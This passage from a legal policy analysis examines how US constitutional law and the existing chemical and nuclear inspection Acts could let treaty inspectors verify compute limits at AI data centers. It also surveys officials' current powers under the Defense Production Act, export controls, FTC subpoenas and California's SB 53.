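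In the charter boat case, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2023, the government had evidence that unregulated fishing in general could deplete an important food supply. The court wanted evidence about charter boats in particular, which accounted for a small share of the fishing in the Gulf of Mexico. By the same logic, Congress would need findings for an AI statute about the training of the most capable models, not about AI in general. Developers' published warnings would help support those findings. The ruling matters in practice because the Fifth Circuit covers Texas, a major location for new data centers.

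A law that covered only the few companies training such models would resemble the mining statute, while one that covered every cluster of 16 chips would be more like the workplace law that the Court struck down in *Barlow's*.

Supporters of a new licensing law would argue that the law could by itself make an industry "closely regulated." They would cite *Biswell*, where the gun statute was recent, and *Dewey*, where the Court refused to exclude new and dangerous industries from that category. Opponents would cite *Barlow's*, where the Court said that a legislature cannot simply extend regulation to a business and then send in inspectors without warrants.

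The same argument is now before the Second Circuit in *Wheely v. New York*. New York City makes companies that dispatch black cars, limousines and similar vehicles report the time and place of every pickup and drop-off each month. Wheely, a ride-hailing company that advertises its respect for privacy, sued in February 2026. In April a district judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled for the city, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports. She reasoned in part that the business was a closely regulated industry because the city regulates nearly every aspect of it.

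Brookins, Unikowsky and Marshall (2026), in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, object that regulators could then remove a company's right to privacy by adding more rules. They also argue that the exception requires something like hundreds of years of detailed government control. The second claim goes too far, because the Court stopped requiring a long tradition in *Dewey*. They accept in a footnote that gun dealing qualified without such a history, because the need for oversight was urgent, warrants could have frustrated inspections and the threat to privacy was small. A licensing law for frontier AI would have to rest on similar grounds, and the threat to privacy would be small only if inspectors stayed away from users' conversations.

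The objection about adding rules is stronger. Someone who opens a gun shop chooses a trade that is already subject to inspections, whereas today's frontier developers built their businesses before any federal licensing law. The government would have a better argument against companies that entered the field after one passed.

A license requirement alone would therefore probably not be enough. A narrow statute with specific findings of danger and a fixed inspection schedule would have a fair chance, but Congress would take a risk by making treaty compliance depend on how judges classify the industry.

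### What a warrant scheme would need

Congress could avoid that risk by having inspectors ask for consent first and get an administrative warrant if the company refuses. The statute would need several elements:

- A rule for choosing sites, fixed before anyone applies for a warrant. It could combine the number of chips, the time since the last visit and a random draw.
- An application that names the hall, the dates, and the equipment and records that inspectors may examine.
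- A judge on call who can decide within hours without notifying the company. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a country only 24 hours to admit a challenge team.
- A duty on staff to unlock cages, identify racks and log in.
- Penalties for defying a warrant, but none for insisting on one.

A rival government's request would be a poor basis for a challenge inspection warrant, because a judge may be unable to examine the intelligence behind it. Under *Barlow's*, specific evidence of a violation can justify an administrative warrant. The statute could specify what counts as such evidence, such as a large power load where nobody has declared a cluster, or chip deliveries that do not match the register.

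An administrative warrant may also be insufficient when the conduct under investigation carries criminal penalties. In May 2025 the US government asked a federal court in the Southern District of Texas for an administrative warrant to search locked rooms at a business for immigrants without legal status. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The government relied on *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo*, a 1981 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington had allowed such a warrant. At that time, employers faced no penalty for hiring these workers. Congress introduced civil and criminal penalties in 1986, and Edison concluded that the search had become "inherently criminal" and therefore needed an ordinary criminal warrant based on probable cause. He also found the request far too broad and held that officials cannot use an administrative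 warrant to search for and seize people.

Edison refused a second, similar application on June 9, 2025. As a magistrate judge in Texas, he cannot bind other judges or overrule *Blackie's*, but his reasoning would be a problem for an AI treaty. The chemical weapons treaty requires states to make violations a crime, and an AI treaty would probably do the same for forbidden training runs. A company could then argue that inspectors looking for such a run are seeking evidence of a crime and therefore need probable cause.

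*Burger* is a good answer, since the Court accepted that regulation and criminal law can pursue the same goal. The immigration request also differed from a treaty inspection because agents wanted to arrest people and had no neutral rule for picking the site. Even so, Congress should keep inspectors separate from prosecutors. *Tyler* offers a model for the handover. Fire investigators can work under an administrative warrant until they have probable cause to suspect arson, and must then get a criminal warrant to search further for evidence to use in a prosecution.

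### Demanding records by subpoena

The government can demand business records more easily than it can enter a building. An agency can issue an administrative subpoena, a written order to hand over documents, without asking a judge or showing probable cause. Under *See*, the demand must be limited in scope, relevant to the agency's purpose and specific enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome. Before suffering any penalty, the company can ask a court to review the demand. In *Patel*, the Court added that this review is required only if the company objects, and it did not prescribe what form the review must take.

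Existing court procedures may give companies enough of a chance to challenge a demand for records before complying. *Brief of the Liberty Justice Center as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* (Schwab, Cosgrove and Leon, 2026) describes two 2025 appeals court rulings. In *Spirit AeroSystems v. Paxton*, the Fifth Circuit considered a Texas law that let the state's attorney general demand company records but did not mention review. While the case was pending, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that companies could seek a protective order under the state's ordinary court rules, and the Fifth Circuit accepted that as sufficient. In *Hudson Shore v. New York*, the Second Circuit upheld penalties for landlords who withheld rental information, because the landlords could first challenge the demands in state court.

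Congress could therefore let an agency ask a cloud provider which customers used more than a given number of chips on certain dates, and give the provider a few days to object in federal court. But the provider would know what the agency wanted and would collect the documents itself, so it could alter or destroy them. An immediate order to preserve the records would reduce that risk without giving the agency access before the court ruled.

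Standing reporting requirements are harder to justify. A treaty agency might want every large cloud provider to report usage data each month, much as New York City collects trip records. McMahon held that the city's rules would be valid even if the industry were not closely regulated, because companies could challenge them in state court. Brookins and colleagues reply that review exists to test the scope of a particular demand, and that a court has nothing to narrow when a rule requires all the records all the time. McMahon saw the blanket requirement as an advantage, because a rule that fixes in advance what every company must report prevents officials from singling anyone out.

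The Second Circuit briefly suspended the reporting rules on April 23, 2026, and on May 28 declined to block them while it considers the appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026), lists the case as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal yet.

Whatever the outcome, an AI regulator would be safer asking for less information. Wheely's lawyers argue that New York could detect tired drivers from the length of their shifts without learning where each passenger went. A regulator that wants to find large training runs could likewise start by asking for chip-hours per customer, without the content of the jobs. This would also answer part of Hans's criticism that regulators collect information about individuals through their demands to technology companies, and that those individuals usually cannot object because only the company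 has the right to.

### The building's owner and the developer inside it

The right to refuse an inspection belongs to the occupant, who is not always the owner. Camara, for example, rented his apartment. The Supreme Court held in *Chapman v. United States* (1961) that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house, and in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to the search of a guest's room.

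A cloud provider's usage records are its own, like the hotel's guest register in *Patel*, so it can hand them over or contest a demand for them. But if a developer leases a whole hall and controls the locks, the hall resembles a hotel guest's room. The provider could show inspectors the loading dock, the corridors and the power meters. The inspectors would need the developer's consent, or a warrant that covers the hall, to enter it. A lease that lets the provider's technicians in for repairs would probably not change this, since a hotel guest who lets cleaners in has not agreed to admit the police.

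Developers often rent the provider's machines instead of a separate space. The provider can then probably let inspectors count the chips and read their serial numbers, because it owns both the room and the equipment. Its consent may not cover the developer's files on those machines. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that people can have privacy rights in phone location records that a technology company holds (summarized in WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). The majority also described emails and documents on third-party servers as "private materials", according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Chatrie was an individual, and the decision does not settle whether a company has the same right in its model weights. An agency could avoid this question by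 naming both the provider and the developer in its warrant.

Closely regulated status would not solve the problem either, because it applies to a business rather than a building. If Congress gave that status only to frontier developers, the cloud provider and its other customers would keep their full Fourth Amendment rights. Inspectors would need the provider's consent or a warrant to cross a shared hall to a developer's racks, and they could not open another customer's racks.

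## Consent and warrants in chemical and nuclear inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and a 2006 Act for nuclear inspections already let international inspectors into privately owned sites in the United States. Under both, officials first ask the owner for consent and, if the owner refuses, ask a judge for a warrant. Neither Act therefore depends on a court agreeing that the industry is closely regulated.

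### The chemical weapons Act

The 1998 Act's inspection rules are in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title. Before any inspection, the government must seek consent from the site's owner, operator or occupant. That person may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present.

For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if an official swears an affidavit, a written statement under oath, that covers eight points:

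- The Convention is in force for the United States.
- The site has to report its activities and is subject to routine inspection.
- The inspection has a purpose that the Act allows, such as checking declared quantities.
- The affidavit names the items, documents and areas to search.
- The visit stays within the annual caps.
- The OPCW chose the site by the Convention's procedures.
- The affidavit gives the earliest start and the latest finish.
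- The visit will not exceed the Convention's time limits unless the company agrees.

A judge who receives a complete affidavit has little discretion to refuse a warrant, because the judge reviews whether the inspection follows the rules and does not consider whether it is a good idea.

The rules for choosing which sites to inspect depend on the chemicals involved. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that countries have made or used as weapons. Schedule 2 contains others that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes on a large scale. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to make toxic ones.

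The OPCW picks Schedule 2 plants for inspection according to risk. It picks Schedule 3 plants and plants in the further category at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. No plant outside Schedule 1 can receive more than two routine inspections a year, and the two randomly picked categories together can receive no more than 20 a year in the United States.

Challenge inspections are much harder to enforce. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has violated the Act or is violating it. Officials must show the judge the evidence or reasons that the requesting country gave. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hosts the inspectors at private plants. Under its *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the OPCW has to give only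 12 hours' notice before its team lands in the United States, and the company has four hours to answer a request for consent, so prosecutors might have to assemble evidence of a crime overnight.

### The nuclear Act

The 2006 Act implements the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a right of complementary access to places beyond the usual nuclear sites. The Act's consent clause in the U.S. Code uses the same words as the chemical Act's, and officials can likewise seek an administrative warrant if consent is refused.

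The nuclear and chemical Acts differ mainly in how officials justify their choice of site. Under the nuclear Act, officials can either swear that the site came from a general plan based on neutral criteria or offer specific evidence that a required report was wrong or incomplete and that the site contains proof of this. Officials with such evidence need only an administrative warrant, whereas the chemical Act requires a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection that the owner refuses.

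The nuclear version looks better suited to AI. Suppose a cloud provider declares 20,000 chips, but its electricity use suggests it has 60,000. An official could swear that the declaration appears to be wrong without having to show that anyone trained a forbidden model. A judge who reasoned like Magistrate Judge Edison in the Texas immigration case might still call this a criminal search, but the official could answer that objection better if the statute treated inaccurate declarations mainly as a regulatory matter.

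Under the nuclear Act, inspectors already at a nuclear site can also ask to see another place on it at two hours' notice, or sometimes less. American officials may then go in without consent or a warrant, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment". Congress did not specify when it would be. Nuclear operators would have trouble objecting because they work under detailed federal licenses. An AI company would have a stronger case, so copying this clause into an AI law would give inspectors less certainty than it appears to.

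### Refusing and obstructing

Both Acts make it unlawful to willfully refuse entry or to disrupt, delay or impede the inspectors. This seems to contradict the owner's right to refuse without a reason.

The offense in each Act covers only access that the Act authorizes, and an ordinary visit to an unwilling owner is not authorized until a judge issues a warrant. A plant manager who declines a BIS request to inspect without a warrant therefore commits no offense, but locking the gate after officials arrive with a warrant is an offense. A manager who consents and then hides records would probably commit one too, because consent also authorizes the inspection.

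This arrangement provides neutral review before any penalty, which Los Angeles failed to offer in *Patel*. Under the two Acts, the only direct result of refusing an inspection is that the government goes to a judge. The exception is two-hour nuclear access, where an operator who turns officials away could learn only afterwards whether the Constitution allowed the officials to enter.

Neither consent clause covers an owner who withdraws consent during an inspection. That could matter in a data center, where inspectors may ask to see something the company had not expected. An AI statute should settle whether the inspectors must then leave and whether they can keep what they have already recorded.

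The nuclear Act's civil penalty for obstruction is up to $25,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The company can request a hearing before an administrative judge within 15 days of receiving notice. A full year of obstruction would cost at most about $9.1 million, roughly the annual pay of three senior AI engineers at the top of the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give. A frontier developer might accept such a fine to protect its secrets, so an AI Act would need penalties that grow with the company's revenue.

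### Why undeclared sites are the hard case

American lawyers studied these problems for the Defense Nuclear Agency before the Convention was finished. Their study, *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman, 1992), advised against relying on warrants for declared plants. If a judge refused a warrant for a challenge inspection, the United States could be in breach of the treaty. The study suggested regulating the plants so closely that inspectors would not need warrants. It also suggested that the negotiators could let a country refuse a challenge inspection that conflicted with its legal obligations.

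The final Chemical Weapons Convention includes a clause that makes some allowance for countries' constitutional duties. A court's refusal to issue a warrant would therefore not automatically put the United States in breach, which made warrants a much safer choice.

Richard Shiffrin of the Justice Department relied on this clause in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 1996. His statement, *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (Department of Justice, 1996), distinguishes declared sites from undeclared ones.

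Shiffrin argued that officials could easily get administrative warrants for declared plants. The OPCW would choose the plants by neutral criteria, and their owners would know from their own declarations that inspectors might come. Chemical makers also had less expectation of privacy than most businesses, because federal laws on waste, toxic substances, air and water already covered most of the plants concerned.

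An undeclared site might be a warehouse whose owner had never dealt with chemical regulators. Shiffrin thought the government might need a criminal warrant to inspect it and might not have enough evidence to get one. In that case the inspection could not go ahead, but the United States would "remain in full compliance". He did not mention the Convention's condition that a country may not use its constitution to hide a violation. Another drawback of the clause is that every other country can rely on its own constitution in the same way.

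The 1998 Act requires a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection without consent, whether or not the company has declared the site. This is stricter than the Justice Department had thought necessary. Shiffrin had expected an administrative warrant to be enough at a declared plant.

Only part of Shiffrin's reasoning applies to AI. A company that had declared its cluster under a clear statute would have little reason to be surprised by an inspection, and an agency could select clusters by neutral criteria. But no body of federal law governs data centers the way environmental law governed chemical plants in 1996. An AI treaty would also need its own version of the constitutional clause, which the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks.

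### Two critiques

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, argued that the Convention was "constitutionally infirm". They expected the Justice Department would usually lack the evidence for a warrant in a challenge inspection. They also objected to a ban on injunctions, court orders that could stop an inspection. The ban was meant to keep judges from putting the United States in breach of the Convention, but they considered an injunction the only adequate remedy for an unconstitutional search.

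They were writing about a bill from April 1997. The warrant section that Congress passed the following year does not ban injunctions, and it requires the probable cause they wanted for challenge inspections, which resolves much of their constitutional objection. Their practical objection remains, since a country with a well-founded suspicion but weak evidence may never get inspectors into the site.

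Nobody knows how serious that problem is. According to BIS's undated *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, no challenge inspection had taken place in the United States or anywhere else, and none appears to have taken place since.

Pilon, the Cato Institute's witness, made the more basic objection that the Fourth Amendment protects people from searches unless a neutral person finds that the facts of the particular case justify one. Regular visits and advance notice do not meet that standard, so he rejected the whole exception for closely regulated industries. He said the courts had let agencies "bootstrap themselves out of the Fourth Amendment" by allowing them to search because they already regulate.

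Congress avoided that exception by requiring warrants, but Pilon's argument would also count against the administrative warrants Congress chose, because they are based on a plan for selecting sites rather than on evidence about a particular site. The Supreme Court has accepted such warrants since *Camara* in 1967, so Pilon is arguing for a change in the law.

Pilon is more persuasive on injunctions. Tanzman had proposed compensating companies after an unconstitutional search instead of letting them get an injunction to prevent it. Pilon replied that this turned a right against searches into a right to compensation. Money would be an especially poor remedy for an AI developer, because nobody can retrieve model weights once a rival has copied them.

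### What happens at a chemical plant

BIS runs inspections at private plants under the rules in BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*. A visit to a Schedule 2 plant goes like this:

1. At least 48 hours before its team arrives at the plant, the OPCW notifies the State Department, which sends the company written notice within six hours or as soon as possible afterwards. BIS asks the company whether it consents. If it has not agreed within four hours, BIS seeks a warrant.
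2. A government advance team usually reaches the area one or two days after the OPCW's notice. If the company wants help, the team assists it in gathering records and preparing the site.
3. When the inspectors arrive, company staff brief them for up to three hours on the layout, the processes and safety.
4. The inspectors tour the site, often by vehicle at first. They then follow the production lines, check records and may interview staff. They have 96 hours unless the leader of the government escort agrees to more.
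5. Within 24 hours of finishing, they go through their preliminary findings with the escort and the company.
6. BIS later sends the company the final report and gives it at least seven working days to comment.

Schedule 3 plants get longer notice (120 hours) and a shorter visit (24 hours). The OPCW issues the final report about two weeks after the team returns, according to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. The plant does not receive a pass or fail grade.

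Government escorts stay with the inspectors throughout, and the lead escort decides whether each request for access is reasonable. The company therefore argues with its own government about what to show, and the government argues with the OPCW. The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent on every visit but bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that an arms control visit would not lead to a pollution case. AI companies might want a similar bar on competition, copyright or consumer protection officials.

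Much of the inspection work is bookkeeping. Inspectors at a Schedule 2 plant ask for a "material balance" covering the previous three years and the current year to date, according to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*. The opening stock plus the amount produced should equal the amount transferred plus the closing stock. If the two sides differ, for instance because of waste or residue left in drums, the company has to explain the difference.

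The boundary of the site has caused more trouble. BIS's five-year review, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), reports that American officials and OPCW teams disagreed several times in the first eighteen months about how much inspectors could see. Fuller tours and clearer guidance on where a plant begins and ends resolved the disputes. BIS sets the boundary by operational control, which can differ from ownership. That test would be hard to apply to a data hall where one company runs the building and another runs the software.

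### Facility agreements

A facility agreement between the US government and the OPCW sets out in advance how inspections of a particular site will work. The company is not a party, but it can help the government prepare, observe the negotiations where practicable and comment on the text. The agreement does not limit the company's right to refuse an inspection.

The Convention requires an agreement for every Schedule 1 site. A Schedule 2 site needs one unless the company and the OPCW agree to do without one. Other plants can ask for one. The Justice Department expected these agreements to encourage companies to consent to inspections, because they would know what they were consenting to.

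In practice, companies have consented to inspections without facility agreements. A 2025 Commerce Department filing, the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, reports only two agreements requested by companies and approved by the authorities. One reason is that the United States had no declared Schedule 1 plants in private industry.

AI companies would have more use for facility agreements than chemical plants do, because inspectors know how to read a plant's storage tanks, pipes and logbooks, but nobody has a standard method for inspecting an AI cluster. An agreement could list the racks that belong to each tenant, the computer screens that inspectors may view and the staff who will log in for them. The developer should then have the same right to take part as the cloud provider.

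### Has anyone ever needed a warrant?

The first inspection of an American chemical plant under the Convention took place in May 2000. BIS had hosted 67 inspections by February 2006 and later held a ceremony for the hundredth. BIS (2008) put the pace at about one a month, and the 2025 filing reports 21 in a year. At 12 to 21 a year, the total would now be roughly 300 to 500.

No public record shows a company forcing the government to get a warrant. Neither the 2006 review nor the 2025 filing describes a refusal, although neither rules one out. BIS reported in 2006 that it had been able to show full compliance at every plant inspected. The warrant procedure therefore seems to be mainly a fallback. Companies know that a judge would almost certainly approve a routine visit, so they would gain little by refusing.

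Chemical companies also had their own reasons to cooperate. Shiffrin told the Senate that the industry strongly supported ratification. The Convention restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, and members that break its rules can also face restrictions. The Commerce Department warns that such barriers would in effect shut American companies out of the international chemicals trade. Hosting inspectors for a few days costs far less, with companies reporting an average of about $24,000 per inspection in the 2006 review. The 2025 filing gives $11,928, perhaps because early inspections were mostly first visits to Schedule 2 plants, which can last four times as long as visits to other plants.

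AI developers have no comparable reason to welcome inspectors. A treaty could give them one by letting members sell advanced chips and cloud services only to countries that accept inspections. Even then, an AI company might refuse more often than a chemical company, because a single visit could expose secrets worth far more than $12,000. Congress should expect officials to use the warrant procedure for AI, since they can't count on consent.

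### A model affidavit for an AI data center

Suppose the United States has joined an AI treaty, and Congress has passed an Act modeled on the chemical and nuclear inspection Acts. A cloud provider has declared a data center hall with 100,000 chips, all rented by one frontier developer. The treaty's inspectors select the hall for a routine visit. The provider consents but the developer refuses, so a federal official applies for an administrative warrant that names both companies. The table lists what the official would swear to and whether each item has an equivalent in AI today.

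| Statement in the affidavit | Model | AI equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI treaty is in force for the United States | Both Acts | None |
| The provider had to declare this hall, and the hall is subject to routine inspection | Chemical Act | None; a treaty and a statute would have to create the duty and set the threshold |
| The purpose is to check the declared number of chips and confirm that no training run exceeded the treaty's limit | Chemical Act | Partial; inspectors can count chips, but no treaty limits training |
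| Inspectors may enter the hall, read serial numbers and power meters, and examine 12 months of usage records | Both Acts | Yes; an official could describe these things now |
| Inspectors will not collect anything beyond what the treaty allows | Nuclear Act | None; no treaty defines what they may collect |
| The hall has had no more than one routine inspection this year | Chemical Act | None; no treaty sets a cap |
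| An international agency chose the hall by a random draw, with more weight for larger clusters | Both Acts | None; the draw is easy to copy, but no agency exists to run it |
| The visit will start and end on stated dates and last no more than 96 hours | Chemical Act | Partial; an official can give dates, but no treaty limits the length |

The warrant itself would also have to name the inspectors, who do not exist yet either.

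A treaty and a statute would fill most of these gaps. An achievable purpose for the inspections would be harder to supply. Inspectors could try to copy the chemical material balance by comparing the chip-hours available with the chip-hours accounted for in usage records. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that a training run could reach their proposed limit with fewer than 300,000 chip-hours, or about 0.4% of the month's total. Idle machines, repairs and failed jobs could easily leave a larger gap. The official could truthfully swear that the inspectors will check the accounts, but balanced accounts would not prove that nobody had trained a forbidden model. Inspectors would also need to examine what some of the jobs did.

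The list of records also needs care because both older Acts keep inspectors away from research data unless the treaty requires access to it. At a chemical plant, this exclusion protects laboratory work that has little to do with the declared production, but a frontier developer's training code and records of past runs may count as research data. If Congress copied the exclusion and the treaty did not clearly require these records, the developer could withhold most of what the inspectors came to see.

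A company no longer connected to the site may hold some of the records. The chemical rules require a plant's previous owner to provide any relevant records it did not hand over in the sale. An AI statute could place the same duty on a developer's former cloud provider. Otherwise, a developer could put its old usage records out of inspectors' reach by moving to another company's data centers.

Congress could also set a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. An AI Act could require owners to declare every cluster above 16 chips but limit routine inspections to clusters above 160 chips, or a much higher number. That would spare many university laboratories from routine inspections, and the agency would still know where their chips were.

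The cap on visits is the rule least suited to AI. Two visits of 96 hours each would cover about 2% of the year, while a cluster of this size could complete a forbidden run in an afternoon. The Convention also allows the OPCW to monitor Schedule 1 plants continuously with on-site instruments. However, according to the 2025 filing, monitoring American companies this way would require their agreement or a warrant, and the OPCW had never used continuous monitoring at a commercial Schedule 1 site.

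## What US officials can already demand from AI companies

Congress has never passed a law on inspecting AI companies, so officials have to use statutes written for other purposes. These let them obtain almost any document and question almost anyone, but give them much less power to enter a data center or test a model.

| Source of power | Documents | Testimony | Premises | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
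| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but probably only with consent or a warrant | Unclear |
| Export Control Reform Act | Yes | Yes | With consent or a search warrant | Only if export controls cover them |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly a copy |
| Congressional subpoena | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly a copy |
| State laws on frontier AI | Set reports | No | No | No |

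### The Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the closest thing in current law to a general power to inspect an AI data center. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct private industry to meet military needs. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand reports, make companies keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect the "premises or property" of any person, including companies.

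Officials can use this power only for the Act's purposes, which since 2003 have expressly included studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Counting the chips in American data centers would fit that purpose well, but checking whether a company has exceeded a treaty's limit on training would fit it badly, because such a limit restricts an industry instead of preparing it for war. A company that raised this objection would have a reasonable chance of winning, since courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes in 2024.

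Two further conditions should be easier to meet. Someone with authority must define the scope and purpose of the inspection beforehand, and officials must confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data. No agency has such data for most of what AI inspectors want.

If a company defies a subpoena, a court can order it to testify or produce documents, but that part of section 705 does not mention entry to its facilities. The next section of the Act lets the government ask for an injunction against any violation, which could include a refusal to admit inspectors. However, the company would learn of the request and could contest it while its chips began running other work.

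Willfully refusing a demand under Section 705 is also a crime, with a penalty of up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A data center manager who turned away officials without a warrant would face much the same risk as the Los Angeles hotel operators in *Patel*, who could be jailed for refusing a demand that no neutral person had reviewed. Section 705 has no consent clause, no list of facts that an affidavit must include and no rule for choosing which sites to inspect. It covers every business in the country, as the workplace safety law in *Barlow's* nearly did. Officials would therefore need either consent or a warrant, and the statute sets no standard for a judge to use in deciding whether to grant a warrant.

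Even the power to demand documents is limited, because a company can keep its original records where they are if it sends the government copies and certifies under oath that they are accurate. An inspector who suspects that usage records are false would want to examine the machine that produced them.

Congress must also renew the Act every few years. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse in October and November 2025. A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law in early September. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* records that a House committee voted 41 to 0 in April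 for a revised Act, so a long lapse seems unlikely.

The President can use Section 705 while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list the section among the exceptions to expiry, so a company could argue that the two-year extension expires with the section.

A permanent power in military law, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, uses the same words about premises and property and would remain in force after a lapse. However, the President can use it only to administer certain chapters on the defense industrial base, so it would be an even weaker basis for checking treaty compliance.

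### How Commerce used the Act for AI

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to collect information about powerful AI models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that developers would begin giving the government their safety test results. The department ran a pilot survey that year, according to FedScoop, and in September proposed a permanent rule.

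Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* summarizes the rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on two kinds of activity they planned for the next six months:

- Training a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- Acquiring or running a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, with very fast connections between its chips.

BIS would then have sent follow-up questions. Such advance notice would help treaty inspectors, who could arrive while a training run was still in progress. But the thresholds were far too high for the treaties researchers have proposed. The training threshold was 100 times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues suggest. At the chip speeds they assume, a cluster would have needed about 50,000 H100s to be reportable, more than 3,000 times their threshold of 16. The department expected to revise the technical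 conditions as the technology advanced, according to the Federal Register (2024).

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the information would help make AI models safe, reliable and resistant to cyberattack and misuse. This already extended the Act beyond factories and munitions. No court ruled on whether that exceeded the Act's authority, because President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 and the department does not appear to have finished the rule. The program relied on the power to demand reports, and nobody seems to have used section 705 to enter an AI company's premises.

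An executive order reproduced in the U.S. Code delegates the President's subpoena power under the section to senior officials. The order refers to subpoenas, so officials who wanted to inspect a building would be safer if the President explicitly delegated the power to inspect too.

### Export control investigations

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can inspect and obtain the records of anyone subject to the controls, and subpoena witnesses. Its agents can search and seize controlled goods, stop vehicles they believe are carrying illegal exports, and carry out search warrants. Companies must keep records of export transactions for five years.

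These powers are well suited to tracing chips, which is one part of an AI inspection. The most advanced AI chips are subject to export controls, so BIS can ask a seller who bought them and where they went, then compare the answers with the buyer's records. A treaty agency building a register of chips would want the same information.

BIS's export-control powers are much less useful once chips have reached an American data center. A company that trains a model in Virginia on chips delivered there has not necessarily exported anything, however large the model. BIS could investigate whether the company had sent the weights abroad or shown controlled technology to a foreign employee, but it could not use the statute simply to find out how much computation the training took.

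Export controls also give the government bargaining power. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use them against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat is credible because the Commerce Department had already used the controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so courts have less room to review them than most other agency decisions. A company might therefore allow an inspection that no law requires.

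### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

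The FTC can demand records without evidence of a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a case about FTC reporting orders, the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. Treaty inspectors have the same aim on a routine visit. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand, but if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce the demand.

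The FTC can require documents, written answers, physical objects and sworn testimony. It may also examine and copy the documents of a company under investigation, but it has no general right to search buildings. Model weights are electronic files, so the agency could arguably demand a copy. A developer would object strongly, and the agency would need enough computing power to run the model and a very secure place to store it.

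The main limit on the FTC's power is what it can investigate. A developer that quietly exceeded a treaty's training limit would not, by that alone, have deceived a customer. If it had publicly promised to respect the limit, the FTC would have a better case, because a false promise can be a deceptive practice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. The FTC also has little authority over nonprofits, so most university clusters are outside its jurisdiction.

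Congress can issue its own subpoenas if they serve a legislative purpose, and WilmerHale expects its oversight of AI to increase in 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes subpoenas for the board of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, as already likely in an inquiry into chips diverted to China. A committee can obtain documents and question executives in public or in private, but it cannot send staff to inspect a data center without the owner's consent. Members also choose their targets for political reasons rather than by following a neutral inspection plan.

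### What state law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the office summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

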